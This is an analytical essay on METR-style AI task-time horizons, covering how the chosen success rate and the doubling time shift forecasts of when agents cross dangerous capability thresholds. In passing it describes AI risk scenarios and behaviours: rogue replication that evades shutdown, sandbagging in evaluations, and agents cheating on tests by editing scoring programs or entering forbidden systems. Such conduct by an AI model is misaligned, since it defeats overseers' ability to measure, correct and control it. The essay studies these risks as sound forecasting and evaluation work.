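Log2 counts doublings, so log2 of 8 is 3. If an agent's 50% horizon is five times its 80% horizon, the 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings behind, which is 16 months when horizons double every seven months. A tenfold gap is 3.3 doublings, which is 12 months when horizons double every 3.6 months. The delay is the same for a ten-hour threshold as for a thousand-hour one.

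On METR's logistic curve, changing the success rate from 50 percent shifts the threshold-crossing date by the horizon's doubling time divided by the slope, multiplied by log2 of the odds of success. With a doubling time of 3.6 months and a slope of 0.6, each doubling of the odds delays the date by six months. An 80 percent success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so its crossing date is 12 months after the 50 percent date. The crossing date for a 20 percent success rate is 12 months before the 50 percent date.

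### How fast horizons have doubled

Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date. The 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days, a difference well within the margin of error. This is the main evidence for a constant shift between levels. METR expects horizons above 80% to show a similar trend, but publishes no trend for the levels below 50% that matter when an attacker can keep trying.

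The starting year changes the doubling time far more than the level does.

| Data | Level | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, 2019–2025 | 50% | 207 days (95% interval 166–240) |
| Original tasks, 2019–2025 | 80% | 204 days |
| Time Horizon 1.1, from 2019 | 50% | 196.5 days |
| Time Horizon 1.1, from 2023 | 50% | 130.8 days (107–161) |
| Time Horizon 1.1, from 2024 | 50% | 88.6 days |

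(The 196.5-day figure uses the original scores for models from before 2023, which METR didn't retest.)

The choice of tasks also affects the estimated doubling time. When METR switched to the larger task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new tasks lowered the 50% horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which made the trend line steeper. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives doubling times from the older data of about 135 days for 2025 and 185 for 2024.

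Uncertainty about human times has less effect. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis, even though the horizons changed a lot. An error that makes every task look twice as long raises the whole trend line without changing its slope. METR may have had stronger people attempting the harder tasks, which could change the slope, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for this.

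Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update on 20 November 2026. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that the length of tasks frontier models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months (110 days). METR's 2025 paper found a doubling every seven months, although news coverage of the update says the original chart showed four. Four months is closer to the trend since 2023 in Time Horizon 1.1.

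Progress looks different on the update's open-ended tasks, which call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The doubling time of 3.6 months therefore describes tasks with checkable results, and a harm argument that depends on research judgement or persuasion needs a separate trend.

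### Whether the gap between levels is widening

The published gaps between 50% and 80% horizons seem to have widened. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a 50% horizon four times its 80% horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 5.5. For Opus 4.6, a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the ratio was about ten.

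If that widening is real, the two horizons have different doubling times, and a constant time shift can't convert one into the other. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew from 59 minutes to 12 hours, doubling every 3.2 months. The 80% horizon grew from 15 to 70 minutes, doubling every 5.1 months. At those rates, the 50% horizon would reach 167 hours, a month of work, in early 2027, and the 80% horizon would reach it in early 2029. The delay would be about two years instead of one, and longer for a longer threshold. Two models are far too few to establish a trend, but they show how much the estimated delay depends on whether the gap is widening.

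Much of the widening seems to come from the fitted curve becoming flatter, which METR's refits partly correct. After an adjustment for noise in the human times, the ratio for Opus 4.6 is 6.0 with the standard logistic curve, 5.5 with the Weibull and 5.0 with a logistic that caps success at 99.5 percent. Without the public tasks, the same three fits give ratios between 4.4 and 5.3. All these ratios are close to the four- to sixfold gap of 2025.

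A fit with one slope for all models also gives a ratio of about five, but it can't show whether the gap has widened, because a shared slope forces the same ratio on every model. Still, it predicts results on unseen tasks better, which suggests that the differences in slope between models are mostly noise.

The gap may still have widened somewhat after these corrections, because they affect older models too. METR estimates that noise in the human times lowers 80% horizons for models of every generation. The original ratios also came from a fitting procedure that lowered 80% horizons, especially for earlier models, until METR fixed it in March 2026. If the corrected gap for older models was closer to four than five, an increase to six would be about half a doubling, or two months at the current pace. The noise estimates are too rough to confirm such a small change.

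A fivefold or sixfold gap puts the forecast 80 percent date eight or nine months after the 50 percent date, compared with 12 months for a tenfold gap. The same correction applies below 50 percent, where the flattened curve makes the 20 percent date too early.

### A month-long task, projected from Opus 4.6

This example uses a threshold of 167 hours and assumes that horizons at every success level double every 3.6 months, starting from Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The 50% horizon of 12 hours has to grow 14-fold, which takes 3.8 doublings, or just under 14 months. The 80% horizon of 70 minutes has to grow 143-fold, which takes 7.2 doublings, or 26 months.

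The second pair of columns keeps the slope of 0.6 but starts from GPT-6 Astra, with the working week of human time reported for that model treated as a 50% horizon of 40 hours on 20 November 2026.

| Success level | From Opus 4.6, logistic | From Opus 4.6, constant failure rate | From GPT-6 Astra, logistic | From GPT-6 Astra, constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | spring 2028 | September 2027 | summer 2028 | end of 2027 |
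| 50% | spring 2027 | spring 2027 | summer 2027 | summer 2027 |
| 20% | spring 2026 | November 2026 | already past | February 2027 |
| 10% | already past | September 2026 | already past | December 2026 |

Lowering the success level from 80 to 20 percent brings the threshold-crossing date forward by two years with the logistic curve, but by only about ten months with a constant failure rate. Both curves give the same date at 50 percent because they start from the same 50% horizon. At 10 percent, one curve puts Opus 4.6 past the threshold when Anthropic released it, and the other does not.

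The newer figures make every date about three months later, but this doesn't necessarily mean that progress has slowed. The line through Opus 4.6 reaches 40 hours in August 2026. METR's trends also use a model's release date, whereas the calculation for GPT-6 Astra starts from the later date of METR's update. Starting from the release date would remove at least part of the difference.

The starting horizon is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is 5.3 to 66 hours, which corresponds to crossing dates from about July 2026 to August 2027. That range is as wide as the shift caused by moving from 50% to 80% success on the logistic curve.

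The 80% horizon of the newest models is less certain. A slope of 0.6 would give GPT-6 Astra an 80% horizon of about four hours. But Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a reconstruction that converts scores on a composite benchmark index into METR's units and puts the frontier 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. Starting from that estimate, the 80% horizon would reach 167 hours in June 2027, a year earlier than in the logistic projection. Naam thinks such reconstructions greatly overstate what agents can do in real work. The 26.7-hour estimate is also hard to reconcile with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, because the ratio between the two would be only 1.5, far below any ratio METR has found for the models above.

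All these dates assume that the 3.6-month pace holds throughout the projection, that it applies equally at every success level, and that the slope stays constant. They also assume that the relationship between task length and difficulty continues beyond the lengths METR has tested well, and that the dangerous tasks resemble METR's.

Even if every assumption holds, METR's published results will show the crossing late. METR takes at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model, doesn't publish a horizon until the model is public, and skips some models. In its May 2026 list, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had no published horizon. A developer could have an agent past the threshold for months before METR's results showed one.

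A predicted crossing date is easier to check if it has already passed. If the logistic curve is right, GPT-6 Astra should now succeed on more than 20 percent of month-long tasks like METR's, compared with about 6 percent under a constant failure rate. An evaluator could distinguish between these two rates with a few dozen such tasks.

### Earlier forecasts and the levels behind them

Kwa and colleagues made the original one-month projection in 2025, at the 50 percent success level. They chose a month partly because new employees start to produce value after roughly that long, so an agent with a one-month horizon might be able to learn the background to a job as a person does. They also couldn't rule out that such an agent, even at 50 percent, could do catastrophic harm. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80 percent interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030, though the paper's introduction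 extends the range to mid-2031. Under the date-shift rule, a fivefold gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons would have put the date for the 80 percent success level in late 2030.

A sensitivity analysis recalculated the date from randomly perturbed data, 10,000 times for each source of error. The sources included the choice of tasks, runs and models, the weighting of tasks, and noise in the human times. The interval stayed about two years wide because few of the perturbed datasets gave a doubling time much longer than eight months.

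The analysis did not account for future changes in the trend, which Kwa and colleagues listed among the main causes of their uncertainty. The trend has since changed, and with a doubling time of 3.6 months, the 50 percent date falls in 2027, before their interval begins. They also ran a version using only the 2024–2025 trend, which put half the probability in late 2026 and 2027. They had little confidence in it because it was based on only seven models, but it now looks like the better forecast.

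Ord calculated how long each success level lags behind the 50% level, assuming that agents have a constant failure rate and horizons double every seven months. In round numbers, the 80% horizon reaches any given length one year after the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon two years after, the 99% horizon four years after and the 99.9% horizon six years after. Each further nine adds two years. The table gives unrounded lags, extends the calculation to low success levels, and adds lags for the current doubling time and the logistic curve.

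| Success level | Constant failure rate, 7-month doubling | Constant failure rate, 3.6-month doubling | Logistic with slope 0.6, 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 43 months later | 22 months later | 40 months later |
| 90% | 19 months later | 10 months later | 19 months later |
| 80% | 11 months later | 6 months later | 12 months later |
| 20% | 9 months earlier | 4 months earlier | 12 months earlier |
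| 10% | 12 months earlier | 6 months earlier | 19 months earlier |
| 1% | 19 months earlier | 10 months earlier | 40 months earlier |

All of these gaps are shorter when progress is faster. On the constant-failure curve, with a seven-month doubling time, agents reach a dangerous task length at 50 percent success about a year after they reach it at 10 percent. With a 3.6-month doubling time, that warning period is about six months.

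Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The scenario used the 80% level, and this choice affects how accurate its forecast appears. In a reply to tdo, the commenter β-redex pointed out that the scenario's accelerating curve reached four hours at the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August. The following February, Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of only 70 minutes, but its 50% horizon was three times the forecast length. Comparing that 50% figure with the scenario's 80% curve would wrongly suggest that progress was ahead of the forecast.

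The group's latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), relies less on horizons. Its five simple models extrapolate other quantities, such as AI systems' research taste and the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated. The forecasters expect that during 2027 a company would rather keep its automated researchers than a team of the best human ones. They were influenced most by METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Faster progress would shorten the time to a threshold at any success level.

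Cotra's forecasts show how much the pace of progress can matter even when the success level stays fixed. In January 2026, when the longest measured 50% horizon was about five hours, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of around 40. Seven weeks later, after Opus 4.6, Cotra expected more than 100 hours. Measured from five hours in November 2025, the first forecast implies a doubling time of nearly six months and the second implies three months. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of a working week amounts to about three doublings in a year, or one every four months, so growth so far has been between the two forecasts.

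### When the doubling time matters more than the level

The time until a crossing is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings still needed. An error in the doubling time therefore shifts the estimated date more when more doublings are needed, while an error in the level shifts it by a fixed amount however far away the threshold is.

Suppose an analyst starts from a 50% horizon of 40 hours and assumes a doubling time of seven months when the true one is 3.6. The predicted crossing date is then 3.4 months too late for a threshold of 80 hours, which is one doubling away, seven months too late for 167 hours, and 19 months too late for 2,000 hours, a year of work. Reading the logistic curve at 80% when the harm requires only 50% makes the date 12 months too late for all three thresholds. Using the wrong success level therefore causes a larger error than the wrong doubling time for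 the two nearer thresholds, but a smaller one for the year-long task. The two errors are equal after about 3.5 doublings, when horizons have grown 11-fold.

The further off the success level is, the longer it takes for the error from a wrong doubling time to exceed the error from the level. If the harm requires only a 10% success rate, using the 50% horizon puts the estimated date 19 months too late on the logistic curve, as much as the wrong doubling time does for the year-long task.

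Forecasts for higher success levels are also more sensitive to a change in the pace of progress, because reaching those levels takes more doublings. If each doubling took 10 percent less time than the last, then counting from GPT-6 Astra, the 50 percent date for a month-long task would come about two weeks earlier, while the 80 percent date would come nearly four months earlier. A 20 percent date that has already passed doesn't depend on future progress. Whether it has passed depends on the curve, so a better estimate of the doubling time can't settle that.

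## Judging whether a measure of usefulness misleads about risk

A threshold-crossing date is useful only if someone has named a threshold. METR came close to naming one in November 2025, when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR considered two developments that could lead to an AI takeover. One is AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times faster. The other is rogue replication, in which an AI acquires the resources to run independently of people and evades attempts to shut it down. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes.

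METR then estimated how far OpenAI's models might advance in the next six months. It resampled its data to get a range of growth rates and starting horizons, allowed for OpenAI having had an equally capable model 60 days earlier, and took the 97.5th percentile of the projections. This gave a 50% horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR believed most other ways of extrapolating would give horizons below 20 hours, which it still considered too short for either danger.

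Twenty hours at 50 percent is therefore a length METR judged safe for two particular harms, but METR didn't say at what length the danger would begin. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of a working week is well past 20 hours, so that judgment doesn't cover the newest models. This doesn't show that either harm has become possible.

METR also used the 80% horizon. It expected this to remain about four times shorter than the 50% horizon, so agents would still fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks. It made a similar argument about deception. A model could have deliberately done badly in the tests, but METR thought sophisticated sabotage was unlikely from a model whose 80% horizon was probably under two hours. A high success level suits that argument because a model that hides its abilities has to keep them hidden in every test.

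METR's report did not cover misuse by people, and a 20-hour limit would be much less reassuring for that risk. An agent with a 50% horizon of 20 hours would succeed 20% of the time on 46-hour tasks if its failure rate is constant, or on 200-hour tasks if its success rate follows a logistic curve with a slope of 0.6. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max two tasks of more than 20 hours, and it failed all five attempts at each. Five independent failures rule out success rates above 45%, but an attacker might need to succeed only 5% of the time.

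Another calculation in the report is more relevant to such an attacker. To check that its tasks were still hard enough, METR calculated the 50% horizon of an imaginary agent that matches the best real agent on each task. It was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes when METR excluded some possibly faulty tasks. METR warns that these figures are biased upwards because they credit whichever agent was luckiest on each task. But someone who can run several agents and keep any result that works is closer to that imaginary agent than to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with a single attempt.

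Evaluators of AI cyberattack capability use different success-rate levels. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's February 2026 estimate that the 80% cyber horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months at both the 50% and 80% levels. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, uses 50% and found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had horizons of about three hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. On a logistic curve with a slope of 0.6, a three-hour horizon at 50% corresponds to an 18-minute horizon at 80%, so anyone comparing Lyptus's horizons with AISI's 80% horizons must first convert them to the same level.

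Developers don't always use a task horizon. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 lists four benchmarks under AI self-improvement, none of which is a task horizon. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) comes closer, giving a task length but no success rate. It announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

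### The demand for 95 percent

Much of the criticism of the 50 percent level comes from people asking whether AI can do a job. After Claude Mythos Preview reached a horizon of about 16 hours in May 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50 percent is a low bar. He wrote that AI still has plenty of room to improve on METR's tasks at an 80 percent success rate, and more at 95 percent, and concluded that there was no need to panic yet. A reader commented below the essay that autonomous commercial use requires a success rate between 95 and 99.9 percent.

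Epoch AI, a research group, had made a similar point about METR's first paper to help explain why AI with a one-hour horizon had not taken over chores such as email. Real tasks often require a success rate of 95% or more, and the best model's 99% horizon on METR's curve was under a minute. Epoch AI acknowledged that the right level is unclear and that people fail too. METR's human testers completed only about half of the one-hour tasks, although some lacked the expertise or gave up out of boredom.

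Low reliability is a good objection to the claim that an agent can replace an employee. On METR's curve, Opus 4.6's horizon shrinks from 12 hours at 50 percent success to about five minutes at 95 percent, so an employer might sensibly refuse to let it work alone. But raising the success level always shortens the horizon and makes the agent look weaker, without changing its chance of completing a 12-hour intrusion. Concluding that an agent can't do much damage because it can't be trusted with a job assumes that only a reliable agent can do damage.

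Marcus was arguing about superintelligence and jobs, not about attackers who can retry. Other readers also take short horizons as good news. One commenter on *tdko's Shortform* called it comforting that task lengths were growing more slowly than people had feared. Slow growth is a reason to expect any given threshold to be reached later, but it doesn't show that a harm needing one success in twenty attempts is still far off.

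The commenter on Marcus's essay who asks for 95 percent also explains when 50 percent is enough. A 50 percent success rate is transformative for a researcher who checks an agent's output, because they can keep the successes and discard the rest, but it would be disastrous for a company that sends the output directly to customers. A ransomware gang is in much the same position as the researcher if failed break-ins have little consequence for it. It doesn't need a person to check the results, since a successful break-in is usually obvious.

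Lewis points out that an agent whose success rate rises from 1 percent to 10 percent is still useless as an autopilot but could make ten times as many scientific breakthroughs. Because the same increase in score can matter greatly in one activity and not at all in another, Lewis concludes that a score can usually show which of two models is more capable, but not by how much.

Task horizons have the same problem. Lewis notes that the 50% horizon was 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, that upgrade added more to the 50% horizon than all earlier AI progress combined. At the 80% success level, the gain was only 40% of all earlier progress. Neither number measures how much more dangerous the model became. The upgrade may have made no difference to a harm that needs near-perfect reliability, but it may have been decisive for one that needs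 a single success.

### Arguments for higher success levels

Either published horizon can be used to measure how fast agents are improving, provided that the two grow at the same pace, as they did in METR's 2025 data and AISI's November estimate. This is a fair reason to use the 80% horizon to measure speed, but not to decide whether an agent has already crossed a threshold, because that depends on the level.

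Some harms do require reliability. METR argues that an AI system trying to survive independently would have to carry out complex operations while hiding from police and fraud investigators. Agents that could solve many hour-long coding problems still made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. A system in hiding that made such mistakes every week probably wouldn't last a year. The argument is weaker for harms whose stages can be retried without losing progress.

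METR treats its benchmark results as a rough upper limit on agents' real ability, partly because of its study of experienced open-source programmers. When the best agents had 50% horizons of about an hour, the study found that using agents brought little or no gain in productivity, even on short tasks. But programmers have to understand an agent's code, fix it and fit it into a project that others will maintain. An attacker may need the code to work only once, so this result is weaker evidence about attacks than about research.

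Failures can also alert people. If an agent's first failed intrusions lead companies to improve their security, later attempts will face stronger defences, and a success rate measured against the old ones will be too high. How much this helps depends on whether anyone notices the failures and can act on them. Companies can fix a weakness in their own networks fairly quickly, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. An evaluator can account for people's responses by estimating how often a failure prevents further attempts, instead of assuming that every harm needs an 80 percent success rate.

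The best case for a high success-rate level is in automated AI research, because the danger there comes from useful work. METR argued that a tenfold speed-up would require close to full automation of engineering, with little oversight. Reviewing and correcting an AI's code probably takes more than a tenth as long as writing it by hand, at least in some areas, so a person who has to check everything can't become ten times faster.

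A simple model shows what success rate this implies. Let r be the time a person needs to check a result, as a fraction of the time the task would take by hand, and let p be the agent's success rate. If the person redoes every failed task, each task takes r + (1 − p) of the original time on average. A tenfold speed-up requires this to be at most 0.1, which gives

p ≥ 0.9 + r

If the agent instead tries again until it succeeds, and each attempt is independent, the person checks 1/p results per task on average. The time per task is then r/p, and a tenfold speed-up requires

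p ≥ 10 × r

| Time to check, relative to doing the task by hand | Success rate needed if a person redoes failures | Success rate needed if the agent retries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 10% |
| 2% | 92% | 20% |
| 5% | 95% | 50% |
| 8% | 98% | 80% |

The model leaves out the time to write instructions and the cost of computing, and it assumes that checking catches every failure. Attempts at the same task also tend to fail together, so the real requirements in the last column would be higher. Even so, the 95 percent success rate that critics ask for is about right for work that people must redo when the agent fails, but much too strict for work that is quick to check and easy to repeat. Many machine-learning experiments are of the second kind. They run in isolation and produce a score that a program can read, and researchers expect many of them to fail.

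The required rate also depends on how much acceleration would be dangerous. If a twofold speed-up is dangerous, the required rate under the same model is 60 percent when checking takes a tenth of the time and people redo the failures, or 20 percent when the agent can retry. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were already improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate and judged that AI assistance likely explained most of the acceleration, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

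### Pass marks set for good work

A success rate also depends on what counts as success. METR's pass mark for its eight-hour machine-learning tasks is the average human score, so an agent that always gets nine-tenths of the way to that score has a success rate of zero. That pass mark may be right for judging whether an agent can replace a researcher, but causing harm may require less. Malware that works on only two-thirds of the computers it reaches could still shut down a hospital, even though that reliability would be poor for a commercial product.

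Lowering the mark that counts as success can change the horizon as much as changing the success level does. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at a task. Three reach the human mark, four reach only a lower mark that would be good enough to cause harm, and three reach neither. The agent's success rate is 30 percent at the human mark and 70 percent at the lower one. If the odds of success rise by the same factor at every task length and the slope is 0.6, lowering the mark makes the 50% horizon 17 times longer.

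Causing some harms requires better performance than ordinary work does. A program that steals data may have to avoid detection as well as run correctly, but a single mistake usually isn't penalized in METR's tasks, as Transformer's critique of METR's graph points out. The critique also notes that when METR scored its tasks for 16 kinds of real-world messiness, no model from early 2025 exceeded a 30 percent success rate on the messier half. Today's models would do much better, but success on a tidy task can still overstate how well an agent would do against a defender.

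Automatic scoring can also be too generous. METR found in later work that success rates drop substantially when reviewers judge the whole result instead of relying on a program. An agent's code may pass every test but be too badly organised to use. For a company, the stricter judgement is usually better. For an attack, it depends on why the reviewers rejected the result. Bad documentation doesn't make malware less harmful, but failing outside the test environment probably does.

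Cheating raises the same question. METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the agent clearly cheated to pass. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, this rule affected 14 of 385 runs and lowered the 50% horizon from 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that in June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours with it counted as success.

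Neither figure is automatically the right one for risk. If an agent passed by editing the scoring program, it hasn't shown that it could do the task, and a real network has no scoring program to edit. If it passed by finding a forgotten password or entering a part of the system it was told to avoid, it used a skill that an intruder would want. An evaluator would have to sort the cheating attempts by whether the same trick would work in the attack described in the harm argument.

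### Tasks that people want done

The tasks also partly reflect what people find useful. METR chose software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research partly because they bear on catastrophic risk, but AI companies also sell these skills. *How to game the METR plot* argues that most of METR's tasks in a crucial range of lengths were security puzzles and machine-learning problems, which companies train their models to solve. That range contained only 14 tasks, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably.

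A company that trains its models on these problems for commercial reasons will lengthen their horizons, and the models may also become better at hacking. But they may not become equally good at laundering money, deceiving a bank's staff or keeping stolen servers running, because companies have less reason to train those skills. A horizon can therefore overstate progress towards a harm that requires those skills. It can also understate the danger if a model is unusually good at something harmful that METR's tasks don't include.

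Chess is an extreme example of how much the choice of tasks matters. Computers of the early 1990s would have had a horizon of hours or days if it were measured on chess, according to a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu that Epoch AI cites, but their skill at chess did not make them more dangerous.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

Evaluators choose benchmark tasks, but companies can also measure agents on work that employees delegate to them. OpenAI did this in November 2026 in a second report, *Research acceleration*. OpenAI estimated that agents completed, without human intervention, 46 percent of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent, The Rundown AI reports.

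These rates give rough horizons if each group of tasks is placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours) and a logistic curve is drawn through the two points.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Slope of the fitted curve | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| Estimated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
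| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80% horizons are far below the shortest tasks in the table. But if the pattern is real, the two horizons do not always grow at the same rate, and someone watching only the 80% horizon of delegated work would have missed most of the change.

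OpenAI's researchers evidently find agents useful at these success rates. In October, the median researcher's use cost $2,400 a day at list prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. So a 50 percent success rate is reliable enough for work when skilled people choose the tasks and check the results.

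Naam uses the same OpenAI data to argue that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what agents can do. At 80% success, horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times longer than those inside OpenAI for matching models. They were 41 times longer than those at Google, which published similar data in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. The 26.7 hours that Naam cites for the strongest model on 1 September is 133 times longer than the OpenAI horizon and 177 times longer than the Google one, so the 80% horizon for real research work is about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes in the table.

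Part of the gap may come from whose time is measured. METR's human times are for people new to a project, and on METR's own code, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who know the code, a task estimated at 12 minutes might take METR's contractors 1 to 3.6 hours. The newcomer's time is probably the better measure for an intruder in an unfamiliar network.

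Impossible tasks, one of the objections that Naam lists, could account for more of it. If 15 percent of the delegated tasks at every length were impossible, perhaps because the idea was wrong or the instructions were incomplete, an agent would have to complete 94 percent of the possible tasks to succeed on 80 percent overall. With a slope of 0.6, the impossible tasks would shorten its 80% horizon by 90 percent but its 50% horizon by only 45 percent. If 20 percent of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon. A comparison at 80 percent is therefore likely to show a much bigger gap than one at 50 percent.

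Researchers may also delegate only the tasks they expect an agent to complete, which raises its success rate. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents failed on 75 percent of complex coding of inference software, which runs trained models. Delegating more of the checking and less of the coding would raise the average success rate even if the agents stayed the same.

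A shift toward tasks that suit the agent could in principle explain the whole increase in its success rate. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80 percent of the tasks that suit it and 10 percent of the others. Its overall rate would rise from 23 to 46 percent if the share of suitable tasks rose from 19 to 51 percent. Better models surely contributed as well, and The Rundown AI gives both explanations. The choice of tasks can also hide progress. If researchers give the agent harder work as it improves, its success rate may stay at 46 percent for years while the agent becomes far more capable.

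These figures are more relevant than a benchmark to harm from faster AI research, because the delegated tasks are part of the research that would be dangerous to speed up. They are much less relevant to other harms. A criminal also chooses which tasks to give an agent, but is looking for weak targets, whereas OpenAI's researchers can't skip a necessary experiment because an easier one is available.

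Counting only unassisted successes makes sense for an AI system acting against its developer, which would have no human help, but it can be too strict when a human attacker is willing to step in. Between January and July 2026, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. If that was still true in October, when agents completed 35 percent of such tasks alone, they completed more than 70 percent in total, with or without help.
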